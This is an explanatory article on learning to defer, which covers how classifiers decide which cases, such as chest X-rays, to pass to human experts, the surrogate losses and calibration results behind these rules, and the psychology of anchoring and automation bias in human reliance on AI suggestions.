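# Learning to defer to human experts, and the problems of over-reliance and unassisted decisions

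## Three ways to divide decisions between a machine and an expert

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for sharing decisions between a model and a human expert. Developers train the model together with a rule that determines, case by case, whether the model or the expert decides. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the technique in *Predict Responsibly*, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely studied ways of combining human and machine decisions. Critics complain that experts come to rely too heavily on the machine's decisions and get no help with the cases the machine passes to them.

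### A classifier for chest X-rays

A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether it shows a lung disease such as pneumonia. A classifier is a program that takes the same image as input and outputs one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Developers train it on many images with known diagnoses. Most classifiers also output a number between 0 and 1 for each label, and the number for the label it chooses is the confidence score. The example outputs in *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* include one scan labeled pneumonia with a score of 0.953 and another labeled normal with a score of 0.937.

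A score of 0.953 can safely be read as a 95.3% chance of pneumonia only if the classifier is calibrated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) defines a classifier as calibrated if, among all cases with a predicted probability of p, a fraction p have the disease. For example, of 1,000 scans with a pneumonia score of 0.95, about 950 should show pneumonia.

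Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases the classifier gets right. A classifier that is right on 90% of scans but outputs a confidence of 0.99 every time is fairly accurate but badly overconfident. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) warns about this combination in medical imaging. A classifier can also be well calibrated and fail to detect illness. If 5% of the people in a screening programme are ill and a classifier gives everyone a 0.05 probability of illness, it is perfectly calibrated and 95% accurate, but it labels everyone healthy and so misses every ill person. Medical studies therefore also report sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears.

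When a system uses a confidence score to decide whether a doctor looks at a scan at all, a misleading score can lead it to make the wrong choice. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of that time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, but that a correction with a single adjustable number worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

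### The machine decides every case

The simplest arrangement is to let the machine decide alone, and tuberculosis screening comes close to this. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening and triage for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline.

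The software outputs an abnormality score, on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 1 (Scott, 2025), and the screening programme compares it with a threshold. A person who scores above the threshold goes on to a laboratory test for the bacterium. No radiologist needs to see the image. The main human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the threshold and so decides how many missed infections to accept in exchange for fewer needless tests. This makes it hard to hold a person responsible for any single result, although a laboratory test checks high scores before diagnosis, while low scores get no such check.

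For WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, a panel looked at three software products with the threshold set to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases. Accuracy varied between settings for both the software and the human readers, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them. The panel noted as a drawback that the software looks only for tuberculosis, whereas a human reader might notice another lung disease.

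### The machine suggests and the expert decides

In the second arrangement, the expert sees the scan and the machine's suggested decision, then decides every case. Most AI in radiology works roughly like this. Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for breast cancer screening, describes how early tools marked a region for the radiologist to inspect and later ones also rated how suspicious it was. Radiologists use both kinds of tool alongside their own reading of the scan.

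Newer systems draft the whole report. In the hospital workflow described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Janus-Pro-CXR writes a report on the X-ray, radiologists paste it into their own reporting system and edit it, and a senior physician signs the result. The transfer, from sending the data to pasting the text, takes about three seconds. The US Food and Drug Administration has granted a breakthrough device designation to a product that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

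The expert is responsible for the decisions, at least on paper. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions. UK radiation rules also require a human to be the final signatory of every report. This takes time, because someone still has to look at each scan, however good the draft is.

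### The machine decides some cases and defers the rest

Learning to defer belongs to the remaining arrangement. Madras and colleagues describe it as a cascade. The model goes first and outputs either a prediction or "pass". After a prediction, the human decision-maker further down the line simply hands that prediction on. After a "pass", the decision-maker decides independently, often with information that the model never had. Write s = 1 for a pass and s = 0 for a prediction, and the output of the whole system is

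(1 − s) × the machine's decision + s × the expert's decision

so that only one of the two terms survives on any given case. A case the machine decides itself is a retained case, and a case it passes on is a deferred case. Coverage is the share of cases the machine retains. The function that sets s is the deferral rule, or "rejector" in many papers, and developers train it with the accuracy of the combined system in view.

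In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) call the underlying principle "separation of responsibilities", meaning that either the machine or the expert decides each case. They find the same principle in the literature under other names, including algorithmic triage and learning to complement.

Some products already divide work this way. ChestLink, from the radiology software company Oxipit, issues the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves every other scan to the hospital's radiologist. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit estimates that its own product can report on up to 30% of daily chest X-rays, and acknowledges that most of the scans left to the radiologist will also turn out normal. ChestLink's rule depends only on the program's own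 confidence, whereas learning to defer also takes the expert's strengths and weaknesses into account.

In September 2026 Vara obtained a CE mark, the European certificate of conformity, for software that clears plainly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, and a monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if its performance figures drift outside set limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the large study Vara cites, with 463,094 women at 12 German sites, tested radiologists who read with AI support. The study therefore measured the software as an adviser, while the certificate covers its use as the sole reader of some mammograms.

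How many cases the machine can keep depends on how many missed illnesses people will accept. Nash and colleagues report sensitivities above 99% from studies that tuned their software to report scans without a radiologist, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans come from ill patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for chest radiographs, so this 10% rate is plausible. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, the software clears 450 healthy people and one ill person and defers the other 549 scans, so its coverage is about 45%. Deferral therefore gives the radiologist fewer scans to read and raises the share from ill patients from 10% to 18%.

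The radiologist is responsible for the deferred scans, but Nash and colleagues find no established framework for who is responsible for the retained ones, including the scan of the one ill patient whom the software cleared. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, others the hospital trust that installed the software. The question is hypothetical in the UK for now, because the rule requiring a human signatory prohibits this kind of reporting.

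### Why people want deferral

The most practical reason to let a machine decide some cases alone is to save expert time, because experts must still read every image if the machine only makes suggestions. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Nash and colleagues, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. In European breast screening programmes, two readers examine every mammogram, even though around 97% of the images are normal, according to Vara.

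A second reason is that people and machines fail on different cases. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detection model that is poor at recognising a rare unpigmented form. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should handle such cases despite its uncertainty, rather than pass them to the doctor. In other cases the doctor may do better, since a doctor usually knows things that the image does not show. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even after a "normal" X-ray.

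Safety is another reason to defer. Banerjee and colleagues assume that full automation is undesirable in high-stakes work and sometimes illegal. Deferral keeps a person on the cases where the machine is most likely to go wrong. This may not satisfy patients, because the machine still handles the scans it doesn't defer on its own. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

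Some doctors also favour dividing cases because they distrust the alternative, in which experts work with AI suggestions. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises a 2025 editorial by the physician Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, who argued that radiologists tend either to disregard such suggestions or to over-rely on them. One of their proposed remedies is to give some cases entirely to the machine, some to the radiologist and the rest to both together.

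The idea also applies outside medicine. Madras and colleagues had loan approvals and bail decisions in mind as well as diagnosis. Content moderation and fraud review are similar in that both involve a steady stream of cases, many of them routine, and too few reviewers to look closely at each.

### The two charges

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) called the deferral setup "suboptimal and potentially dangerous" in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, a short preprint that also starts from lung X-rays. They argued that experts may over-rely on the machine's decisions because of anchoring bias, roughly the pull of whatever answer a person sees first, and that experts get no help with the hard cases the machine defers to them. Both outcomes, they argued, defeat the purpose of combining people and machines, which is to improve decisions and reduce effort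 without loss of human control. They proposed learning to guide, in which the machine supplies information about every case and the human makes every decision.

The March 2026 version of their longer paper keeps both criticisms and extends them to separation of responsibilities in general. To anchoring it adds automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to over-trust the machine's decisions and ignore one's own opinion. It argues that if experts merely go along with the machine, the human oversight that governments increasingly require exists in name only. The second criticism is now qualified, with the deferred cases described as "typically hardest".

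In the longer paper, Banerjee and colleagues also concede that dividing up the cases can improve a team's decisions on average, and that this is provable under suitable conditions. But they object to the lack of what they call synergy, where human and machine both contribute to the same decision and improve that individual decision. A system that assigns each case to exactly one party cannot offer this.

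The two charges may not concern the same cases. The first, over-reliance, is about a person who sees the machine's decision, so the longer paper places it on the cases the machine retains. But under separation of responsibilities, the expert does not decide those cases. In the cascade of Madras and colleagues, the person just passes on the machine's prediction, and with ChestLink no radiologist reads the scan. Over-reliance can change the outcome only if somebody sees the machine's decision and can overrule it. An expert who can do that is working with a suggestion, as in the second arrangement.

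The objection that experts are left without help applies to deferred cases, and it assumes that the expert sees nothing from the machine. That is true in the formal definition, but not always in practice. According to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, Sectra's marketplace listing for ChestLink, the scans left for the radiologist come with overlays and labels for up to 75 kinds of finding. These give the radiologist some help, but also show them the machine's opinion before they have formed their own.

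## How a system learns which cases to defer

Confidence rules like ChestLink's are decades older than learning to defer. They are called the reject option, because the classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimum rule and a general relation between a system's rejection rate and its error rate.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model, in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty c. If the most likely label has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.1, for example, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. This rule works only if the classifier is well calibrated.

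Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the rejected case, which was Madras and colleagues' main objection to it. Ordinary rejection learning applies a constant penalty each time the system passes on a case. Learning to defer replaces that constant with the expert's actual loss on the case. They proved that the two methods coincide if the expert has the same loss on every case, so Chow's rule is a special case of learning to defer.

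Few experts are like that, and the difference can affect fairness as well as accuracy. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer fewer cases from that group, even where its confidence is low.

### The loss and the best possible rule

Most later work uses the set-up from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Each training case has three parts: an input x, such as a scan, its correct label y, and the expert's decision m. The label and the expert's decision should come from different people, and collecting both is expensive. In the chest X-ray example from *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and m the reading of one who took no part in it.

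Training produces two functions. The classifier h takes x and outputs a label. The deferral rule r takes x and outputs 0 to retain the case or 1 to defer it. The loss on one case is

1[h(x) ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 0] + (1[m ≠ y] + c) × 1[r(x) = 1]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The number c is the cost of asking the expert, in units of one error. Averaged over all cases, this is the 0-1 system loss, and with c = 0 it is simply the error rate of the machine and expert together.

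The best rule follows from comparing the two options on a single input. Write η(x) for the probability of the most likely label and a(x) for the probability that the expert is right on cases that look like x. Retaining the case has an expected loss of 1 − η(x). Deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − a(x) + c. The system should therefore defer when

a(x) − c ≥ η(x)

and otherwise output the most likely label. Because a(x) averages over whatever else the expert knows, the deferral rule can't tell apart two patients with identical scans, even if the expert could diagnose one of them at a glance. The formula also takes the expert's accuracy as fixed, whatever mix of cases the rule sends.

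Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds:

| Kind of scan | Number | Machine right | Expert right | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 750 | 96% | 92% | −4 points |
| Subtle | 200 | 75% | 82% | +7 points |
| Rare | 50 | 54% | 58% | +4 points |

The machine alone gets 897 scans right and the expert alone 883. With no penalty for deferring, the best rule leaves the routine scans to the machine and defers the other 250 to the expert, which gives 720 + 164 + 29 = 913 right answers at a coverage of 75%. With a penalty of 0.05 per deferral, the machine also keeps the rare scans, because the expert's advantage on them is only 0.04, and the total falls to 911.

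Any confidence threshold between 75% and 96% would also have reached 913 here, because it defers exactly the subtle and the rare scans. The two approaches give different results when the expert has time for only 50 scans. The 50 on which the machine is least confident are the rare ones, and deferring them gives a total of 899. Deferring 50 of the subtle scans instead, where the expert's advantage is largest, gives 900.5 on average.

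The gain is only 1.5 scans per thousand because the expert is more accurate than the machine on both kinds of scan. If the expert had been right on only 50% of the rare scans, deferring them would have given 895 correct scans per thousand, which is worse than never deferring.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work on the system loss above, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss the same. The loss then jumps when a single case switches from one label to another or from the machine to the expert. It is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but far from the best.

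The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that gradient descent can lower. A surrogate is useful only if lowering it leads to good deferral decisions. Mozannar and Sontag say that the loss of Madras and colleagues lacks the guarantee of this that they wanted, and they set out to build a loss that has it.

### The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag

Their idea is to treat "defer" as one more label. With K ordinary labels, the network outputs K + 1 scores: g₁ to g_K for the labels and g_⊥ for deferral. A standard function called softmax turns these into positive shares that sum to 1,

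p_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_k exp(g_k)

and the system takes the option with the largest share. If that option is deferral, the expert decides.

Mozannar and Sontag start from a general loss for problems in which each option i has its own cost c(i):

L = −Σ_i (c_max − c(i)) × log p_i

Here c_max is the cost of the worst option on that case, so each option's weight is c_max minus that option's own cost. Since −log p_i falls as p_i rises, training increases the shares of options with costs far below c_max.

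Now put in the costs of deferral without a charge for the expert's time. The correct label costs 0, every wrong label costs 1, and deferral costs 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The worst option always costs 1. The correct label therefore has weight 1, the wrong labels have weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 only when the expert is right. What remains is

L = −log p_y − 1[m = y] × log p_⊥

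The term −log p_y is the ordinary cross-entropy loss used to train almost any classifier, and it rewards a large share for the correct label. The other term rewards a large share for deferral, but it is present only on cases the expert got right. Because the shares must sum to 1, training on a case the expert got wrong pushes the correct label's share up and deferral's share down. On a case the expert got right, the two terms compete, and the outcome depends on how they balance over many similar cases.

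Averaged over all cases that look like x, the loss becomes

−Σ_i η_i(x) × log p_i − a(x) × log p_⊥

where η_i(x) is the probability of label i. A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The label probabilities sum to 1 and the expert's accuracy adds a(x), so the best shares are

p_i = η_i(x) / (1 + a(x)) and p_⊥ = a(x) / (1 + a(x))

All the shares have the same denominator, so the deferral share is largest exactly when a(x) exceeds the probability of every label. This is the best rule again, with c = 0. For the subtle scans, the shares are 0.41 for the likelier label, 0.14 for the other label and 0.45 for deferral, so the system defers. For the routine scans, they are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48, so the machine decides.

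This property is called consistency, and it means that any model that minimises the expected surrogate loss also minimises the system loss. It assumes an ideal learner that can represent any function and has seen the whole distribution of cases. A real network trained on a few thousand labelled scans can fall well short of this ideal. Mozannar and Sontag also offer an adjustable number α that shrinks the first term on cases the expert gets right, so that those cases have less influence on the classifier's training. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that consistency is no longer guaranteed if α is anything other than 1.

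An alternative is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer when the expert seems more likely to be right than the classifier. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also finds the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which it fails because the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. Most cases belong to a group that no straight line can sort but that the expert labels perfectly, while a straight line could sort the rest well. A classifier trained alone compromises between the two groups and probably sorts neither well. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can ignore the group that goes to the expert and fit the other one.

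### Probabilities greater than 1

A hospital may want to know more than whether to defer. To fill 50 places with the scans on which the expert's advantage is largest, it needs an estimate of a(x) for each scan. The surrogate seems to supply one, since the formula for p_⊥ can be turned round to give

a(x) = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥)

Verma and Nalisnick noticed that the estimated chance that the expert is right can exceed 100%. An expert who is never wrong should produce a deferral share of exactly one half, but softmax allows higher shares. A share of 0.6 gives an estimate of 150%.

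They trained a system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the expected calibration error (roughly the average gap between the stated and actual chance of being right) was still 7.58%.

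The deferral decisions can still be correct despite this, because they depend only on which share is largest. But rounding ties all the impossible values at the top, which breaks any ranking.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, an approach called one-vs-all. For chest X-rays, one classifier would estimate whether the patient has pneumonia, and another whether the expert will be right. Each has its own output between 0 and 1, so no estimate can fall outside that range. In their experiments, the calibration error fell to 3.01% and accuracy was similar or better. They also proved that the new loss is consistent too. The drawback is that the label probabilities no longer sum to 1. They warn that one-vs-all classifiers might also do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare, and both conditions are common in medicine.

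In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the 2020 loss's unbounded estimates of expert accuracy to its symmetry rather than to softmax. The loss treats all K + 1 outputs as interchangeable, although the K label probabilities must sum to 1 and the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can take any value from 0 to 1. They proved that every symmetric loss of this family has the same defect, and that a bounded estimate can be obtained only by modifying the unbounded one. Their own loss applies softmax to the label probabilities and gives the expert's accuracy a separate bounded output. It is consistent, and its estimates stay in the valid range.

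That seems to settle the theoretical dispute, but a valid range does not guarantee good calibration, which still has to be checked on real data.

### When a perfect pair exists and training misses it

Consistency guarantees apply to learners that can represent any function, but developers often have good reasons to use simpler ones. Training examples with both a true label and an expert's decision are expensive to collect, so there may only be enough data to train a small model. Many developers also take a large pretrained network and train only its last layer, which amounts to fitting a linear model.

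Mozannar, Lang and their co-authors studied this situation for two labels, where the classifier and the deferral rule each divide the cases by a flat boundary. They built an artificial dataset on which at least one such pair makes no errors. Every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

They then proved that changing the loss cannot remove the difficulty. Even when an error-free linear pair is guaranteed to exist, no algorithm can reliably find, in reasonable (polynomial) time, a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently.

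The proof assumes an expert who answers "0" to everything. The machine must then use one boundary to choose which cases to decide itself and another to label those cases correctly. Doing both at once amounts to learning the overlap of two half-spaces, a problem already known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, and real scans may be easier.

Mozannar and colleagues propose two methods. The first formulates the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, which a commercial solver can solve exactly for datasets of moderate size. The second is a new surrogate loss, RealizableSurrogate, which is "realizable-consistent", meaning that if an error-free pair exists among the models under consideration, minimising the loss finds one. The hardness theorem still applies, so training is not guaranteed to reach that minimum quickly. In their experiments, the loss performed well and remained competitive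 with earlier losses on non-linear models.

### Training the deferral rule afterwards

Joint training has another weakness when asking the expert has a cost. In the general loss, for example, the cost of deferral could be c = 0.1, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. On a case the expert gets wrong, deferral is then the worst option at 1.1. The correct label has a weight of 1.1, but every wrong label also has a weight of 0.1, because even a wrong answer from the machine saves the expert's fee. With 100 labels, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9, nine times that of the correct label. With so much weight on wrong labels, the classifier underfits, meaning it fails to learn patterns that are in the data.

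In *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) identified this problem and proposed separating the two tasks. Developers first train a classifier as usual. They then hold it fixed and train a deferral function on top of it to defer when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the cost of the expert. This post-hoc approach also suits large pretrained models, which are too expensive to retrain for each new expert.

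With a single expert and no penalty for deferring, the second step becomes a two-way classification problem, as *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows. When the machine and the expert are both right or both wrong, the loss is the same whoever decides, so the rule depends only on cases where exactly one of them is right. The task is to predict which one. If the machine and the expert make errors independently, only 68 of the 200 subtle scans would be such cases: 41 that only the expert gets right and 27 that only the machine does. A large dataset can therefore contain relatively little information about when to defer.

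In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) instead imagine two reweighted versions of the data, one giving more weight to cases the machine handles well and the other to cases the expert handles well. The method defers a case if it is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version than of the machine's. It gives each case a score, so a hospital can change the share of deferred cases by moving a threshold, without retraining. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and more robust across differently corrupted datasets.

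A learned deferral rule doesn't always beat Chow's confidence threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines pairs of models in which the second takes over from the first, and notes that a learned rule may do no better than the threshold if the second model's errors are hard to predict. The same reasoning applies to people. A deferral rule can learn that a radiologist tends to miss a particular kind of shadow, but it can't predict mistakes caused by tiredness or chance from the scan alone.

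### Limits on expert time

The best rule defers every case on which the expert's advantage exceeds the cost of deferring, however many there are. If one expert is better than the machine and all colleagues on every case, the rule sends that expert every case, which is unworkable in a hospital or bank.

One remedy is to cap the share of deferred cases during training, as Mozannar and colleagues do in their integer programme. Another is to raise c until the experts can handle the workload. In the 1,000-scan example, any c between 0.04 and 0.07 defers only the 200 subtle scans. To defer only 50, the hospital would have to set c at exactly 0.07, where the machine and the expert tie on every subtle scan, and then choose 50 of them in some other way.

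Both remedies assume that capacity is known in advance. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that staff take days off and work different shifts, so a system has to account for the day's capacity when it assigns cases. Their system, DeCCaF, has a classifier and a separate model that estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. A program then assigns each batch of cases at the lowest expected cost within each person's limit. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision per training case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed a decision from every member. It can also assign a higher cost to a missed fraud than to a false alarm.

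In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The analysts were simulated because large datasets with several human decisions per case are scarce. Relying on simulated experts is a common weakness in the field, because their errors follow a pattern that the researchers wrote. It is easier to learn when to defer to such an expert than to a person whose errors may follow no clear pattern.

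Alves and colleagues also make a practical case against joint training. A classifier that specialises in the cases it will keep becomes worse at the ones it is likely to defer, and it has to decide those itself if the experts are unavailable. Whether this risk outweighs the benefit of specialisation, which Mozannar and Sontag's straight-line example shows, depends on how limited the model is and how reliably an expert will be available.

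### Several experts, queues and language models

By 2026 much of the theoretical work had moved from one expert to many. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that adding experts can make a system worse when it is trained with the standard surrogate, even though the best rule can always ignore the experts it doesn't need. They trained a small image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and gradually added simulated dog experts, each 85% accurate on its own five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs. As the team grew, the classifier got worse, and eventually so did the whole system.

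The cause is the denominator of the shares, which is 1 + a(x) with one expert but 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies with several. On a subtle scan with one expert, the two labels have shares of 0.41 and 0.14. With five experts who are each right 82% of the time, the shares shrink to 0.15 and 0.05, so the classifier has a much smaller difference to learn from. The problem occurs even when deferral is free, so the earlier remedies for costly deferral don't fix it.

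Liu and colleagues' solution, PiCCE, credits on each training case only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. The sum of accuracies then no longer grows as experts are added. They prove that the method is consistent and can recover the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) goes further and drops the shared list of labels and experts that surrogates had used since 2020, so labels and experts no longer compete for the same shares.

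*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all the training data exist before the system starts work. Cases arrive one at a time, experts come and go, and their accuracy may drift, for instance through fatigue. The only feedback is whether the option the system chose was correct. The paper measures performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. It proves that, for linear models and under certain technical assumptions, regret after T cases grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

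In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) apply the online approach to large language models that answer some queries and pass others to a queue of human experts. One way to gauge the model's confidence is to generate several answers to the same query and count how many agree. The system then weighs the expected harm from a wrong answer against the harm from deferral, including the delay to every query behind it in the queue. If deferral is a fifth as harmful as an error, the system defers queries on which the model is less than 80% accurate. If a long queue makes deferral half as harmful as an error, the system defers only queries on which the model is less than 50% accurate.

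The system has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it finds out whether the model was right only when it defers a query and an expert answers. If an early estimate is too optimistic, the system stops deferring queries at that level and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which leads to more deferral at first and less as evidence accumulates. They prove that this method's regret is close to the lowest possible. In tests on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen language models, taking the queue into account helped a great deal when experts were slow, but not when they cleared each query before the next arrived.

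Their model assumes that the experts are always right. The deferral rule then depends only on the machine's confidence and the current penalty for asking an expert. This is Chow's reject option with a penalty that rises and falls with the length of the queue.

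## What anchoring, automation bias and over-reliance mean

The formulas for deferral assume that the expert has a fixed chance of being right on each kind of case. Critics who raise over-reliance argue that this chance can change once the expert sees the machine's answer. They describe the problem with several terms from psychology, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

### Anchoring

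Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to stay too close to a value they saw or worked out first. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and usually adjust too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

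The anchor can also come from a person's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and stayed too close to the result. A radiologist's first impression of a scan could also act as an anchor, with no machine involved.

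A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about Africa, so any influence it has on the estimate is a mistake. But people should be influenced by a suggestion from a reasonably accurate machine. To show anchoring on such a suggestion, a researcher has to show that it moved people further than it should have.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it leads to. In an error of commission, a person accepts an incorrect output without examining it, as when a radiologist reports a tumour because the software wrongly marked one. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system didn't flag it.

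Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The boundary between complacency and automation bias is unclear. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. On that view, an error of omission is a sign of complacency.

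### Over-reliance, under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting the machine's output when the person had good reason to reject it. Anchoring, automation bias and complacency are explanations of that behaviour. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when the person had good reason to accept it. One possible cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as regarding the system's advice as inferior.

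Many studies use simpler definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance and object to it. They imagine two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation from the machine, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the simpler definitions, a loan officer who follows both recommendations relies appropriately on one and over-relies on the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the machine was expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time. The phrase "good reason" in the definitions above has the same purpose.

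### One X-ray and three radiologists

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, but the shadow on the X-ray is faint and the software suggests "normal". Three radiologists each see the suggestion and report the scan as normal.

The first radiologist signs the report without searching the image. This is automation bias, since the software's output has replaced the radiologist's own search. It is not anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because the radiologist made no estimate that the suggestion could distort.

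The second radiologist searches the whole image, which alone would justify estimating a 60% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Among patients with images like this one, the software outputs "normal" for 80% of the healthy and 40% of the ill. The suggestion of "normal" should therefore halve the odds to 0.75 to 1, a chance of 43%, but the radiologist estimates 27%. This is anchoring without automation bias, because the radiologist searched for and weighed the evidence but gave the suggestion too much weight.

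The third radiologist does the same search and arrives at 43%. The reasoning is sound, and "normal" is still the more likely label. (In practice a doctor would probably order another test at either 43% or 27%, since missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm.) A study that recorded only the final labels would count all three as identical cases of over-reliance.

### How researchers measure reliance

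The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the suggestion. But the person might have given the same answer alone. Many studies count only agreement with wrong suggestions, which has the same problem because people and machines often make the same mistakes.

Researchers can solve this problem by asking people for a provisional judgement before showing them the machine's suggestion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports how often people adopt the machine's advice after initially disagreeing with it, and excludes cases of initial agreement because they do not clearly show reliance. Researchers can then also separate good switches from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for this. Relative AI reliance covers people who start with a wrong answer and switch to a right suggestion, and relative self-reliance covers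 people who start with a right answer and keep it despite a wrong suggestion. Medical researchers use the term "negative consultation" for cases where a wrong suggestion overturns a right answer.

Even a negative consultation can be a sensible decision that turned out badly. The method can also miss automation bias. It makes everyone examine the case before they see the suggestion, so it cannot detect people who would otherwise have skipped that step. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a procedure with a provisional judgement.

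For numerical answers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

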